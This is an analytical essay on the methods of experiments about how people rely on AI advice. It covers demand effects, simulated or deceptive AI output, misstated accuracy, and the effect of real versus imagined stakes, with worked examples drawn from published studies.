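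De Quidt and colleagues argue that weak cues are strong enough for most studies, since few studies announce their hypothesis. They check this indirectly against five earlier dictator game studies that had changed how anonymous the players were or whether a white foreigner was present, the kinds of changes critics had suspected of creating demand effects. Those changes lowered giving by about 21% on average, while weak cues changed it by 17% and strong cues by 42%. This is decent support for the strong cues, but it suggests that the weak ones may be slightly too weak where participants have good reason to suspect what the researcher wants.

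The cue must also leave the task itself unchanged, which may be the hardest condition to meet in studies of advice. A participant who reads that the researcher expects people to follow the assistant may conclude that the assistant is accurate. If he follows it more for that reason, the 68% is no longer a limit on how people behaved in the original study. The two investment tasks offer some reassurance. The cues had about the same effect whether or not participants knew the odds, although those who did not know them could have taken an expectation that people would invest more as a tip. Still, judging the adviser's quality matters more in a reliance study than any comparable judgment does in an investment game. A researcher could ask participants to estimate the assistant's accuracy and see whether the cues change their estimates.

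The estimate of −16 requires stronger assumptions than the interval from −30 to −2. The cues must be informative enough to give participants with and without the label the same belief about what the researcher wants, and both groups must respond equally strongly to that belief. If the first assumption holds, the equal gaps of 14 points support the second. If it fails, the estimate may be biased despite the equal gaps. The true effect could then be −10, for example, which is still within the interval.

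Reading the equal gaps as evidence that the label creates no demand effect of its own requires a further assumption, called monotone sensitivity, under which a larger response to explicit cues goes with a larger hidden demand effect. De Quidt and colleagues show that this assumption can fail when two conditions give participants different beliefs about the researcher's aims, as adding a warning label may well do.

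### The dispute over size

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, the political scientists Mummolo and Peterson (2018) also tested for demand effects. They repeated five published experiments in surveys with more than 12,000 respondents and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. In one experiment, respondents chose between news articles from outlets friendly or unfriendly to their party. In another, they said whether the United States should attack a country that was developing nuclear weapons. The survey told some respondents that the country was a democracy and others that it was not.

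The quantity of interest was the change in the treatment effect:

demand effect = treatment effect with the hypothesis revealed − treatment effect without it

If respondents help researchers confirm their hypotheses, this difference should be positive. Mummolo and Peterson found no sign that it was, although revealing the hypothesis did make respondents more likely to identify it later. In two experiments, they also told some respondents to expect one result and others the opposite, in case people were already behaving as predicted. This had no detectable effect either.

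Mummolo and Peterson then offered some respondents a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among MTurk workers, the effect of calling the country a democracy grew by 14 points, and the effect in an experiment on attitudes to welfare grew by about five points, which was borderline significant. Respondents from Qualtrics, a survey company, did not produce the effect even when offered the bonus. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that respondents are largely unable to help confirm the hypothesis. That seems right for the Qualtrics sample, but the MTurk workers could sometimes help when paid, so their failure to help without the bonus looks more like indifference.

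More recent work also finds small effects or none. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) covers the moral dilemma about quitting a job, a dictator game and an attempt to change attitudes to social groups. Revealing the hypothesis did not detectably change behaviour in any of them. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence for economists in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the potential impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it.

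The broadest evidence suggests that demand effects are larger and less predictable. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies and finds that explicit cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.31. That interval is for the average effect. Individual effects varied widely, so the demand effect in a particular study could fall well outside it. The 0.21 is not directly comparable with the 0.13 from the eleven tasks, because the 0.13 is the gap between two opposite cues.

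One possible explanation for the difference between these results is how much work the participant has to do. A cue to "invest more" specifies an action, and anyone who wants to oblige can move a slider. In the survey about attacking a country, each respondent saw only one version of the description, so a helpful respondent had to work out what the other version probably was and which way to change the answer. Reliance seems closer to the investment task because it is so easy to change.

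The size of demand effects also depends on how much attention participants pay. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents could not identify a hypothesis they had read minutes before. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, discusses the suggestion by a researcher named Sood that this is why demand effects did not appear. If so, the null results are less reassuring, because respondents who skip the hypothesis probably skip much of the treatment as well. A film-production task with many such participants would understate the warning label's effect on people who read it. In the representative panel that de Quidt and colleagues used, about 65% of participants failed an attention check, and those who passed responded more strongly to the cues. Doctors who sit with a researcher for an hour in a hospital study may pay more attention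 than people taking an online survey, which would leave more scope for demand effects.

Money could reduce demand effects, but the evidence is mixed. Strong cues changed the amount of key-pressing about three and a half times as much when it was unpaid as when it was paid. In other tasks, de Quidt and colleagues found that participants responded to the cues about equally whether their choices were real or hypothetical. The stakes in those tasks were only a dollar, so larger sums might still make a difference.

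None of these experiments involved taking advice, from an AI or anyone else, and most of the evidence comes from people filling in forms online. *The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings*, a systematic review, found only seven eligible studies, one of them an experiment. The small average effects are a reasonable starting guess for a reliance study run on a similar platform. They are weak evidence about a particular warning label, and even weaker evidence about professionals observed at work.

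### Asking participants what they guessed

A much easier check is to ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. If few name the hypothesis, researchers often conclude that demand effects are unlikely. The cue experiments show why this is a weak test.

Participants can guess what researchers want without acting on it. In one of the eleven tasks, they decided how much of a dollar to send to another player, who received double that amount and could return some. As de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth report in their *Online Appendix*, 61% of participants given a weak cue to send more thought the researchers wanted high amounts, compared with 11% of those cued to send less. Yet the two groups sent 46 and 43 cents on average, a difference that chance could easily explain.

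A researcher also could not have told mild demand from severe demand using the questionnaire alone. Weak and strong cues shifted participants' stated beliefs about equally, although the strong cues changed their behaviour more than four times as much.

Participants who guess a study's hypothesis incorrectly may still have been influenced by demand effects, because they may have acted on a hint and forgotten it, or never put it into words. A correct guess may be luck, or the participant may have thought of the hypothesis only when asked. Mummolo and Peterson offered six or seven hypotheses, so random guessing would succeed about 15% of the time. Among respondents who had not been told the hypothesis, 33% chose correctly. De Quidt and colleagues offered only two options, and they acknowledge that the answers may be subject to demand effects.

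Removing the participants who guessed the study's purpose correctly can make the bias worse. In the film-production task, the label probably makes the purpose easier to guess. If 40% of participants with the label guessed the purpose, compared with 15% of those without the label, removing them would take more people out of the labelled group, perhaps the most attentive ones. The two groups would then no longer be comparable, despite the random assignment.

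Mummolo and Peterson avoid this problem by using respondents who took part in more than one experiment. They sort people by whether they guessed the first experiment's hypothesis, then compare treatment effects in the second, where conditions were randomly assigned afterwards. Among respondents who had received no information about the first hypothesis, the effect was six points larger for those who guessed correctly, a difference that could easily be chance. Taken at face value, and given that 38% had guessed correctly, the difference would inflate an average effect of 18 points to about 21. To see how much such a bias would matter, Mummolo and Peterson subtracted three points from each of 40 effects in earlier survey experiments. Four effects that had not been significant changed sign, and two others lost their significance. However, guessing one hypothesis was a poor predictor of guessing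 another, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.36, so sorting people by their first guess probably put many in the wrong group.

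## Manipulated information and simulated AI

Demand effects arise when participants guess what the researcher wants. Even participants who guess nothing have to act on what the researcher tells them, and in studies of AI advice some of that information is often false. In the film-production task, for example, the researcher wrote the assistant's recommendations and falsified some of the figures in the briefing. Fabricating material gives researchers more control over a study, but it also affects what the results mean.

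Researchers manipulate information in four main ways:

| Practice | What the researcher gains control over | What participants must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing the AI's output | How often the advice is wrong, and in what way | An AI system produced the advice |
| Misstating the AI's accuracy | How much participants trust the system at the start | The stated accuracy holds for the cases they will judge |
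| Choosing cases where the AI errs | How many errors each participant sees | The cases are typical of the system's work |
| Altering the facts | Which answer the evidence supports | The briefing and any feedback are true |

One study may combine several of these methods. The film-production task uses invented output and altered facts, but its instructions do not mention the assistant's accuracy.

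### Inventing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, are unusually open about why they simulated an AI. They tested whether people rely less on wrong advice when the software makes them think first, for example by asking for their own decision or making them wait. Participants recruited on MTurk saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour.

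The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The researchers explain that they did not train a real model because they wanted control over the type and prevalence of its errors. Every error took the same form: the system overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and proposed replacing the second highest, which was actually a low-carbohydrate food. (The suggested replacements were less artificial, since the researchers calculated them from a database of flavour molecules.)

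This control allowed a direct comparison. Among the 199 participants in the analysis, those who saw the advice immediately with an explanation chose the AI's wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those whose software made them think first. The wrong advice also lowered accuracy, though less for those made to think first. For the same meals, people found the right ingredient 49% of the time without any AI, 8% with the immediate advice and 27% when made to think first.

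However, these figures describe reactions to a mistake that the researchers designed. A real image-recognition system might also list foods that aren't on the plate, or fail mostly on unfamiliar dishes, and users might learn when to be careful. The 16-point difference could be larger or smaller for errors like those.

Participants also had to believe that the system was real. Some waited 30 seconds while a message stated that the AI was processing the image, although no AI existed. In *The AI behind the curtain*, a blog post on deception in such experiments, Jason Collins (2026) asks whether participants believe claims like this and whether they follow the advice less if they don't. He notes that researchers rarely check.

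Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs about the source of advice have little effect on how persuasive they find it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the promised $200 or to someone online for $300. The language model GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants read that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, yet the two were about equally persuasive. A false label could therefore distort answers to a trust questionnaire while leaving behaviour almost unchanged. However, moral dilemmas have no agreed right answers, and people may care more about who is advising them when they are choosing a medical treatment.

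### Misstating the accuracy

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a real statistical model as its AI, but the researchers exaggerated the model's accuracy. They were studying anchoring bias, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point, which here was the AI's prediction. In their first experiment, 47 MTurk workers used facts such as weekly study time and past failures to predict whether students would pass a class.

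The workers began with 15 practice cases, after which they saw the right answer and the AI's prediction. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and picked practice cases for which this was true. The model was 70.8% accurate on all its training data and 66.5% accurate on held-out test data. The workers then completed 36 test cases without feedback. The researchers reversed a correct prediction in eight of these cases, so only 58.3% of the predictions shown in this phase were right.

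Rastogi and colleagues defend the gap between 85% and 70.8% as realistic. A model often does worse on cases that differ from those it learned from (distribution shift), and its users may then trust it too much. This justifies studying exaggerated accuracy claims, which people do meet outside the laboratory. But it does not justify the reversed predictions, which caused most of the drop in accuracy. The AI was right in 21 of 36 cases (58.3%), and without the reversals it would have been right in 29 (81%).

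Reversed predictions are also strange errors because the model had been right about these cases, so the facts on screen usually pointed away from the advice. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds to decide and 67% of the time when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions only about 10% of the time, although seven of those 28 were wrong. If these figures are right, participants overlooked most of the model's real mistakes and spotted about half or more of the artificial ones, so the reversed cases understate how often people would follow its real errors. Because the 10% figure is so low, Collins suspects it is a mistake.

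Collins (2025) argues in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that it is a mistake to call participants' reliance on the AI a bias. They heard that the AI was 85% accurate and then saw it perform at about that level, so in his view relying on it afterwards was a reasonable use of the information they had.

A calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose the instructions for the film-production task describe the assistant as 85% accurate, and a participant deciding alone would be right 65% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the assistant is no more likely to be wrong when the participant is. Each decision has two options, so whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

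participant wrong, AI right: 0.35 × 0.85 = 0.2975

participant right, AI wrong: 0.65 × 0.15 = 0.0975

probability that they disagree: 0.2975 + 0.0975 = 0.395

probability that the AI is right when they disagree: 0.2975 ÷ 0.395 ≈ 75%

Based on what the participant knows, switching to the AI's answer has about a 75% chance of being the right choice. But the AI is right in only eight of the 12 decisions, which lowers that chance to about 52%. At the 58.3% accuracy in the student experiment, it would be 43%, and the participant would do better to keep the first answer.

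Participants could not detect the false claim of 85% accuracy by counting how often they disagreed with the assistant. Over 12 decisions, they would disagree an average of 4.7 times with an assistant that was 85% accurate and 5.4 times with the actual assistant.

The assumption of independent errors is unrealistic, since the participant and the AI may both get a difficult case wrong. But relaxing it tends to strengthen the argument for switching. With independent errors, the participant and the 85%-accurate AI are both wrong in about 5% of cases. If they were both wrong in 10%, the AI would be right in 83% of disagreements. Even if they were never wrong together, the AI would be right in 70% of disagreements.

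The participant's knowledge of the particular case matters more. The 65% is an average, and someone who is justifiably 90% sure of one decision should keep it even if an 85% accurate AI disagrees. To show that participants who followed wrong advice reasoned badly, a researcher would need to show that they had similarly strong evidence for their own answer or good reason to doubt the stated accuracy. Otherwise, following the advice is overreliance only in the sense that the advice was wrong. Participants who saw the reversed predictions came closest to having such evidence, because they had practised the task and could see facts that favoured the opposite answer.

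Collins raises the same problem with the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which participants were again told that the AI was 85% accurate, although its accuracy was around 60%. When the AI was wrong, people working without it were more accurate than people working with it, and the researchers took this as evidence of harm from anchoring. Collins points out that participants could have avoided that harm only by ignoring the AI completely. They would then have lost its help when it was right, which is when the groups with AI did much better.

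Exaggerated accuracy claims can still do harm, and the experiment is useful for estimating how much wrong advice people will accept from an oversold product. But if people accept the advice because of the exaggeration, the obvious remedy is to correct the claim, whereas slowing people down would make sense if the cause were anchoring bias.

### Choosing the cases and altering the facts

A researcher can create a misleading impression of an AI without saying anything false. In the hotel-review experiment in the first section, the classifier was 86% accurate but wrong on half the reviews that participants saw. Other researchers go further and use only cases that the AI gets wrong, as in some experiments with film-trivia questions. Rastogi and colleagues instead chose cases for their practice phase that made the AI look better than it was.

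Selecting errors is an efficient way to measure how often people follow advice when it is wrong, but it greatly exaggerates the share of all decisions in which they follow wrong advice. In the film-production task without the warning label, a third of the advice is wrong and participants follow 60% of the wrong advice, so they follow wrong advice in 20% of their decisions. If a real assistant erred once in 50 decisions and people still followed 60% of its errors, the figure would be 1.2%. The 60% might change, though, because people who rarely see an error may stop checking, or because the AI's rare errors may be in cases that people also find difficult.

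Researchers have the most control when they manipulate the information participants receive. *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans* (Sharan and Romano, 2020) used a card game with ten rounds. In each round, participants saw four cards numbered from 0 to 9 and guessed whether a fifth, face-down card was higher or lower than the fourth. Some received suggestions supposedly from an AI algorithm, others received suggestions supposedly from earlier participants, and a control group received none. The suggestions were random, and so was the feedback on whether each guess was correct. The researchers wanted to see how personality affects trust without the quality of the advice influencing the results.

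Several participants wrote afterwards that the suggestions seemed arbitrary, and Sharan and Romano acknowledge that this could have reduced trust and confounded their results. Participants had good reason to notice, because if the cards and suggestions were independent, an average of one suggestion in ten would have been impossible, such as "lower" after a 0. The false feedback also affected one participant in the AI group, who said she lost trust after following suggestions and being told her answers were wrong, although this feedback was random too.

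The 56 volunteers who thought an AI had made the suggestions agreed with 5.02 of the ten on average, and the 57 who thought people had made them agreed with 4.58. Sharan and Romano conclude that people trust AI more. But half the suggestions were "higher" and half were "lower", in random order, so someone who ignored them would agree with five on average. The AI group therefore shows no sign of following the advice. The difference comes from the other group, who seem to have slightly avoided suggestions they thought came from people. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test.

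The film-production task avoids this kind of suspicion because its altered figures agree with the wrong recommendations, but this also means participants cannot detect the errors. To test whether people can catch an AI's mistakes, researchers have to leave some sign of them. If the signs are absurd, the study may instead measure how quickly participants recognize the manipulation.

### Using a real language model

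The experiments with meals, student grades and cards date from around 2020, when a researcher who wanted a capable AI adviser for an unusual task usually had to build one or fake one. They are now more useful as history than as evidence about current systems. Language models can give fluent advice on almost any subject, and Collins observes that deception is becoming less common in the literature as researchers use them. He adds that this gives researchers less control.

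Landes and colleagues tried to keep both in their second experiment, which had 490 participants. They told participants that they had created a system called AdviceAI and needed help testing it. The system was GPT-4o with instructions to give either useful or useless advice. Participants first answered some moral dilemmas, then asked AdviceAI about problems of their own choosing and received real replies. In the useless version, a person who asked about teammates not doing their share got advice about daily interpretive dance and potted plants.

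Participants then saw one of the original dilemmas again, along with advice from AdviceAI. GPT-4o had also written this advice, but for the earlier experiment, and everyone advised to take the same side of a dilemma read the same text. The live conversation made the system believable even though the advice had been prepared in advance.

After asking two questions of their own, participants rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed participants' answers to the dilemma. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge AI advice one answer at a time. That is plausible, but the prepared advice may have made the useless version seem suddenly better. After reading it, participants who had used that version rated the version's quality at about 0. A consistently bad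 system might have lost their trust.

A third experiment, with 663 participants, also supports the conclusion. Everyone used the useful version, but the reasons given for its final recommendation varied. A recommendation with no reasons was about as persuasive as one with good reasons, but one backed by absurd reasons, such as the predictions of fortune-telling squirrels, moved people about seven points in the opposite direction on a 100-point scale.

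Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested consistently bad assistants directly. In the first three of their four experiments, students answered 30 questions on science, probability, logic and general facts, each with two options, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer. For the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the student's first answer. The table shows how often students changed their minds in that conversation:

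| Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| The one the student was most confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| The one the student was most confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust the bad assistant when they had feedback, but the assistant's record made no significant difference when they didn't. Students who were unsure of the answer and had no feedback can hardly be blamed for deferring to the assistant, because they had little reason to prefer their own judgment. Even the students in the last row, who had been right and 95% confident on average, might reasonably have deferred if they knew that their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Jones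 and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, and students answered only about half of the 30 correctly.

The consistently wrong assistant is artificial. Guessing would get half of such questions right, so an assistant that is wrong every time must have access to the right answers. Jones and colleagues left it out of their fourth experiment and used the always-right and half-right versions, which they considered the most realistic. The 21% and 61% figures are therefore better evidence about an assistant that someone has set up to mislead than about one that makes ordinary mistakes.

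Their third experiment also suggests that older simulations understate how persuasive current systems are. Some students had no conversation and saw only a line stating which answer was correct, which is all the advice many simulated systems gave. That line changed their minds 17% of the time, compared with 42% for a conversation.

Real models, however, are harder to control than scripted advice and can become unavailable between experiments. When assigned a wrong answer, the assistants gave in to the participant in 8% of conversations. That rose to 54% on a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, where the assistant had to argue that the starter reaches half its tenth-day size on day five, though the correct answer is day nine. Jones and colleagues also had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for the fourth experiment because GPT-4.5 was no longer available.

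### The dispute over deception

Experimental economists would reject many of these studies on principle. Collins quotes the economist Andreas Ortmann, who wrote in 2019 that deception through "acts of commission" is "factually banned" in laboratory experimental economics. The ban covers false statements but not omissions. Researchers could therefore select cases where an AI errs if nobody claims that they are typical, but they could not present invented advice as an AI's output.

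The boundary between accurate and deceptive information is not always clear. Rastogi and colleagues' figure of 85% was true of the practice cases. Collins also describes experiments by Logg and colleagues, who wanted to compare advice from people with advice from an algorithm without deceiving anyone. They gave everyone the average of earlier participants' estimates and told some that it came from an algorithm. Averaging is technically an algorithm, but Collins doubts that participants imagined something so simple.

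One of the economists' reasons for the ban is that suspicious participants behave differently. Collins gives the example of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people who suspected a trick were less likely to go along with the group. In the calculation above, if participants think there is a 50% chance that the claim of 85% accuracy is false and the advice is no better than a coin toss, their estimate of the AI's accuracy falls to 67.5%. The probability that the AI is right when they disagree with it falls from 75% to 53%. A researcher who sees them reject the advice may conclude that they distrust AI, when they distrust the researcher's claim about its accuracy.

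The other reason is that deception can harm later studies. Participants often learn about the deception when researchers explain the study afterwards, and many take part in studies regularly through platforms such as MTurk. An economist who truthfully describes an assistant as 85% accurate may then recruit people who have learned not to believe such claims. This harm doesn't fall on the researchers who used deception, so they have little incentive to avoid it.

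Psychologists reply that they cannot study many questions without deception, and that ethical rules and a full explanation afterwards protect participants. Jones and colleagues stated in their consent form that the study involved some deception, and later gave participants the correct answers to all the questions. Landes and colleagues recruited only Prolific users who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception.

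Deception is easier to justify as necessary in some studies than in others. Researchers can't learn how people respond to an assistant that argues for false answers if they tell participants which answers are false. But a researcher who wants participants to believe that an AI is 85% accurate could usually find a task on which a real system is that accurate.

Consent and explanations afterwards address the ethical objection better than the economists' objection, since both tell participants that researchers sometimes lie. But the damage may be smaller than economists fear. The students in Jones and colleagues' second experiment had read that the study involved deception and that their adviser might be wrong, yet about 90% of those who received no feedback still changed their answers when they were unsure. Suspicion cannot have lowered that figure by much. It could have mattered more in the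 third experiment, where some of the students who kept answers they were confident in may have distrusted the researchers more than the assistant.

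## Real and imagined consequences

A participant can believe everything in the briefing and still have little reason to decide carefully. In the film-production task, for example, nothing depends on the choices. Researchers who want to fix this problem talk about "raising the stakes", but they use the phrase to mean at least four different things.

The easiest way to add consequences to a task is to make up a story. In a task about making a film, for example, researchers could tell participants that the studio will go bankrupt if the film runs over budget. Participants know there is no studio, so the story can affect them only if they imagine the stakes or take it as a hint about how the researcher wants them to behave.

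A small bonus, such as ten cents for each correct answer, makes the consequences of a decision real but minor. It also signals that the researcher cares about accuracy, and participants may respond to that signal as much as to the money.

Experiments hardly ever impose a loss that would matter to participants, such as a week's wages, because an ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers take that much from volunteers. Many studies frame a bonus as a loss by announcing the full sum and deducting from it for errors, but a participant who leaves with 80 cents less than expected is barely worse off.

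Finally, a bad decision can harm other people. If a real film collapses, the crew goes unpaid. A researcher can imitate this on a small scale by letting one participant's decisions determine another's pay, but the participant lacks the role and the threat of professional sanctions that usually come with responsibility for others at work.

### Two kinds of hypothetical bias

Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the difference between results obtained with imagined consequences and those obtained with real ones. *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (Fitzgerald, 2024) examines 36 older studies that compared the two and finds that imagined stakes changed the typical value of at least one outcome in 26 of them. When people say what they would pay for public goods such as environmental services, estimates of the bias range from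 35% to 200%.

Some newer studies find no significant difference for outcomes such as patience or willingness to take risks, and other researchers cite them as a reason to leave out payment. Fitzgerald objects that these studies compare levels, whereas most modern experiments set out to measure a treatment effect. The two biases are different quantities:

hypothetical bias in a level = average with imagined stakes − average with real stakes

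hypothetical bias in a treatment effect = (treated − control, imagined stakes) − (treated − control, real stakes)

Suppose a researcher repeats the film-production task with real consequences and gets these rates of following wrong advice:

| Stakes | No warning label | Warning label | Average | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | −15 points |
| Real | 55% | 50% | 52.5% | −5 points |

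Participants without the label are now slightly more careful. Those with the label no longer reject advice just to be helpful, since doing so now has consequences for them. The average is the same as before, so the hypothetical bias in the level is zero. But the bias in the treatment effect is −15 − (−5) = −10 points, so two-thirds of the label's apparent effect came from the lack of consequences.

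Equal averages do not rule out a biased treatment effect. The bias in the overall average equals the bias in the control group plus the bias in the treatment effect multiplied by the share of participants who got the treatment. Here that is 5 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. Conversely, even a large bias in the average does not imply that the treatment effect is biased.

Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and a treatment. In one, people divided five euros between themselves and a stranger, and the treatment was whether the money started in their own envelope or the stranger's. Using imagined rather than real money raised the share they gave by 9.3 percentage points and changed the effect of the starting envelope by −9.5 points. In another, imagined purchases made people 18 points more likely to buy yogurt, but changed the effect of shopping in virtual reality by only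 five points. In the third, which tested whether an arbitrary number sways people's estimates, the stakes shifted the average estimate by six points out of 100 but barely changed the arbitrary number's influence.

These results are good evidence that the bias in a level is a poor guide to the bias in an effect. They do not show that imagined stakes usually distort treatment effects, because none of the three biases in those effects was significantly different from zero. But the data are too noisy to rule out such distortion. The 9.5-point change, for example, is compatible with anything from no change to about 20 points. Fitzgerald notes that if a sample is just large enough to detect a treatment effect, detecting a bias half that size can take eight times as many participants.

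He also cites a vaccination study in which donation-based incentives lowered people's stated willingness to get vaccinated but raised the number who actually did. He concludes that economists should keep real stakes as the default, and that finding no bias for one treatment is weak evidence about another. On that view, even a perfect study of stakes and warning labels wouldn't show whether stakes matter for explanations.

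### When checking pays

Stakes may matter in reliance studies partly because checking advice takes time. The film-production task currently gives participants nothing to check, so suppose the researcher adds a folder with the original price quotes, and finding the relevant one takes a minute. Participants who follow every recommendation without opening the folder are right in eight of 12 decisions (67%), while those who check are right 95% of the time. At $12 an hour, the minute spent checking is worth $0.20.

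gain from checking one decision = bonus × (0.95 − 0.67)

With a bonus of $0.10, checking a decision earns an average of $0.028 and takes time worth $0.20. A participant who checked all 12 decisions would spend 12 minutes, worth $2.40, to earn about $0.34 more. Not checking is the sensible choice unless the bonus exceeds about $0.71 (0.20 ÷ 0.28).

If a working producer stands to lose $50,000 by picking the wrong town, the same 28-point improvement is worth $14,000. She would check even if her time cost a hundred times as much as the participant's. The same person could therefore consistently accept every recommendation in the study and verify every figure at work. The 60% rate would then measure only what people do when checking isn't worth the effort.

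The calculation assumes that participants know both accuracy figures, and they usually don't. Someone who believes the assistant is right 90% of the time expects checking to add only five points, and would need a bonus of more than $4 to make it worthwhile. Others check without a bonus, out of pride or because they worry that the researcher will reject their work. The $0.71 figure can therefore help judge whether the money in an experiment gave participants a decent reason to check, but it doesn't predict when they will start checking.

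Some uses of AI at work also have low stakes. An employee who skims an AI system's summary of a routine meeting has about as little to lose as a participant in a laboratory study, so a study with trivial stakes may be fairly realistic for that kind of reliance.

### Ten cents for a film question

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports the most extensive test of small payments. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They picked details that online text seldom mentions, so that the language model would nearly always be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

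In the first two experiments, accuracy did not affect pay. Participants without AI declined 36% of the questions in one and 44% in the other. Those who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%.

The other three experiments randomly assigned both access to AI and payment for accuracy. Participants in the paid groups gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, on top of a basic fee of £0.30. In Study 2, this rule appeared once, and participants rated their confidence in each answer. In Study 3, the rule appeared with every question, and there were no confidence ratings. Study 4 was like Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared without participants asking for it.

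| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

These figures allow both calculations from Fitzgerald's distinction. In Study 3, payment changed the level of declining, raising it by nine points without AI and by six with it. It hardly changed the effect of AI on declining:

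(2 − 32) − (8 − 41) = −30 − (−33) = 3 points

That is well within the range expected by chance, as are the corresponding figures in the other two studies. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people decline more often, but that this effect would be smaller when AI was available. None of the three studies supported this prediction.

The result for right answers is different. The bias is (11 − 28) − (16 − 27) = −6 points in Study 3 and −7 in Study 4. Both are statistically significant, but the −2 points in Study 2 are not. An unpaid version of this experiment would therefore overstate how much wrong AI advice reduces accuracy, at least compared with a version that pays ten cents. Most of the reduction remained even with payment, however, with access to AI lowering the share of right answers by 11 to 16 points.

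Payment seems to have worked partly by making people consult the AI less. The average number of requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in Study 2, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. Participants could also have looked up the answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. But if the money had led many to do so, it should also have helped people without AI, and it didn't in Studies 3 and 4. More likely, some participants trusted their own memory over the AI's answer.

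Whether the money itself was responsible is less clear. The sums were identical in Studies 2 and 3, yet payment had no significant effect on declining in Study 2 and a clear effect in Study 3, where a reminder accompanied every question. Participants in Study 2 may have forgotten about the ten cents. Alternatively, six reminders that wrong answers cost money may have strongly suggested to participants in Study 3 that the researchers wanted fewer wrong answers, in which case part of the change is a demand effect. Study 3 also dropped the confidence ratings, which may have been encouraging people to guess, so comparing the two studies can't establish whether the money was responsible.

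The confidence ratings help to explain why people kept answering. Under this payment rule, answering earns money on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 2, participants who had AI and were paid for accuracy rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 for those without AI. Given their confidence, it mostly made sense for people with AI to answer. But they got 17% of the questions right and about 81% wrong, which works out to a loss of roughly 38 cents over the six questions, about as much as the basic fee.

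A larger payment would not make people reject an answer they believe. It could give them a reason to check the answer, but they could do so only if they had the means.

### Larger sums, no better reliance

Two studies used more money, and neither found that it improved reliance.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* returned to the task of telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. In its current version, 302 people recruited through Prolific judged 24 reviews before and after seeing advice that was wrong half the time. Each participant worked under three payment rules in random order. One paid $0.50 for every correct decision. Another paid the same but deducted $0.80 for every wrong one. The third paid $0.50 only for correct decisions made within 30 seconds.

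The threat of a deduction worsened reliance, although the researchers had expected it to help. The rate at which participants kept a right first answer after wrong advice (RSR) fell by 6% among those who saw no explanations and by 8% among those who saw explanations written by ChatGPT. In the ChatGPT group, the rate at which participants corrected a wrong first answer after right advice (RAIR) also fell, by 5%. The paper's original 2024 version, based on different data, had concluded that people use AI advice more appropriately when stakes are high and more often reject it when it is wrong.

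The new data give good reason to doubt the original conclusion, but they don't establish the reverse. In the paper's regression, the payment rule did not significantly predict RAIR or RSR. It did predict overall accuracy, mainly because people did worse under time pressure. The measures are also noisy. Each participant saw only four pieces of wrong advice under each rule, and people get about 55% of these reviews right on their own, so a typical RSR score is based on about two decisions.

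The study did not compare real stakes with imagined ones either, since even its mildest rule paid 50 cents per review. The threat was also less severe than it looks, because the researchers guaranteed everyone $20 an hour and made up any shortfall.

A simpler explanation for why the deduction didn't help may be that people can barely tell genuine reviews from fake ones, so trying harder wouldn't make them much better at it. Someone who is right 55% of the time would expect to lose about eight cents per review under the deduction rule, with no obvious way to avoid it.

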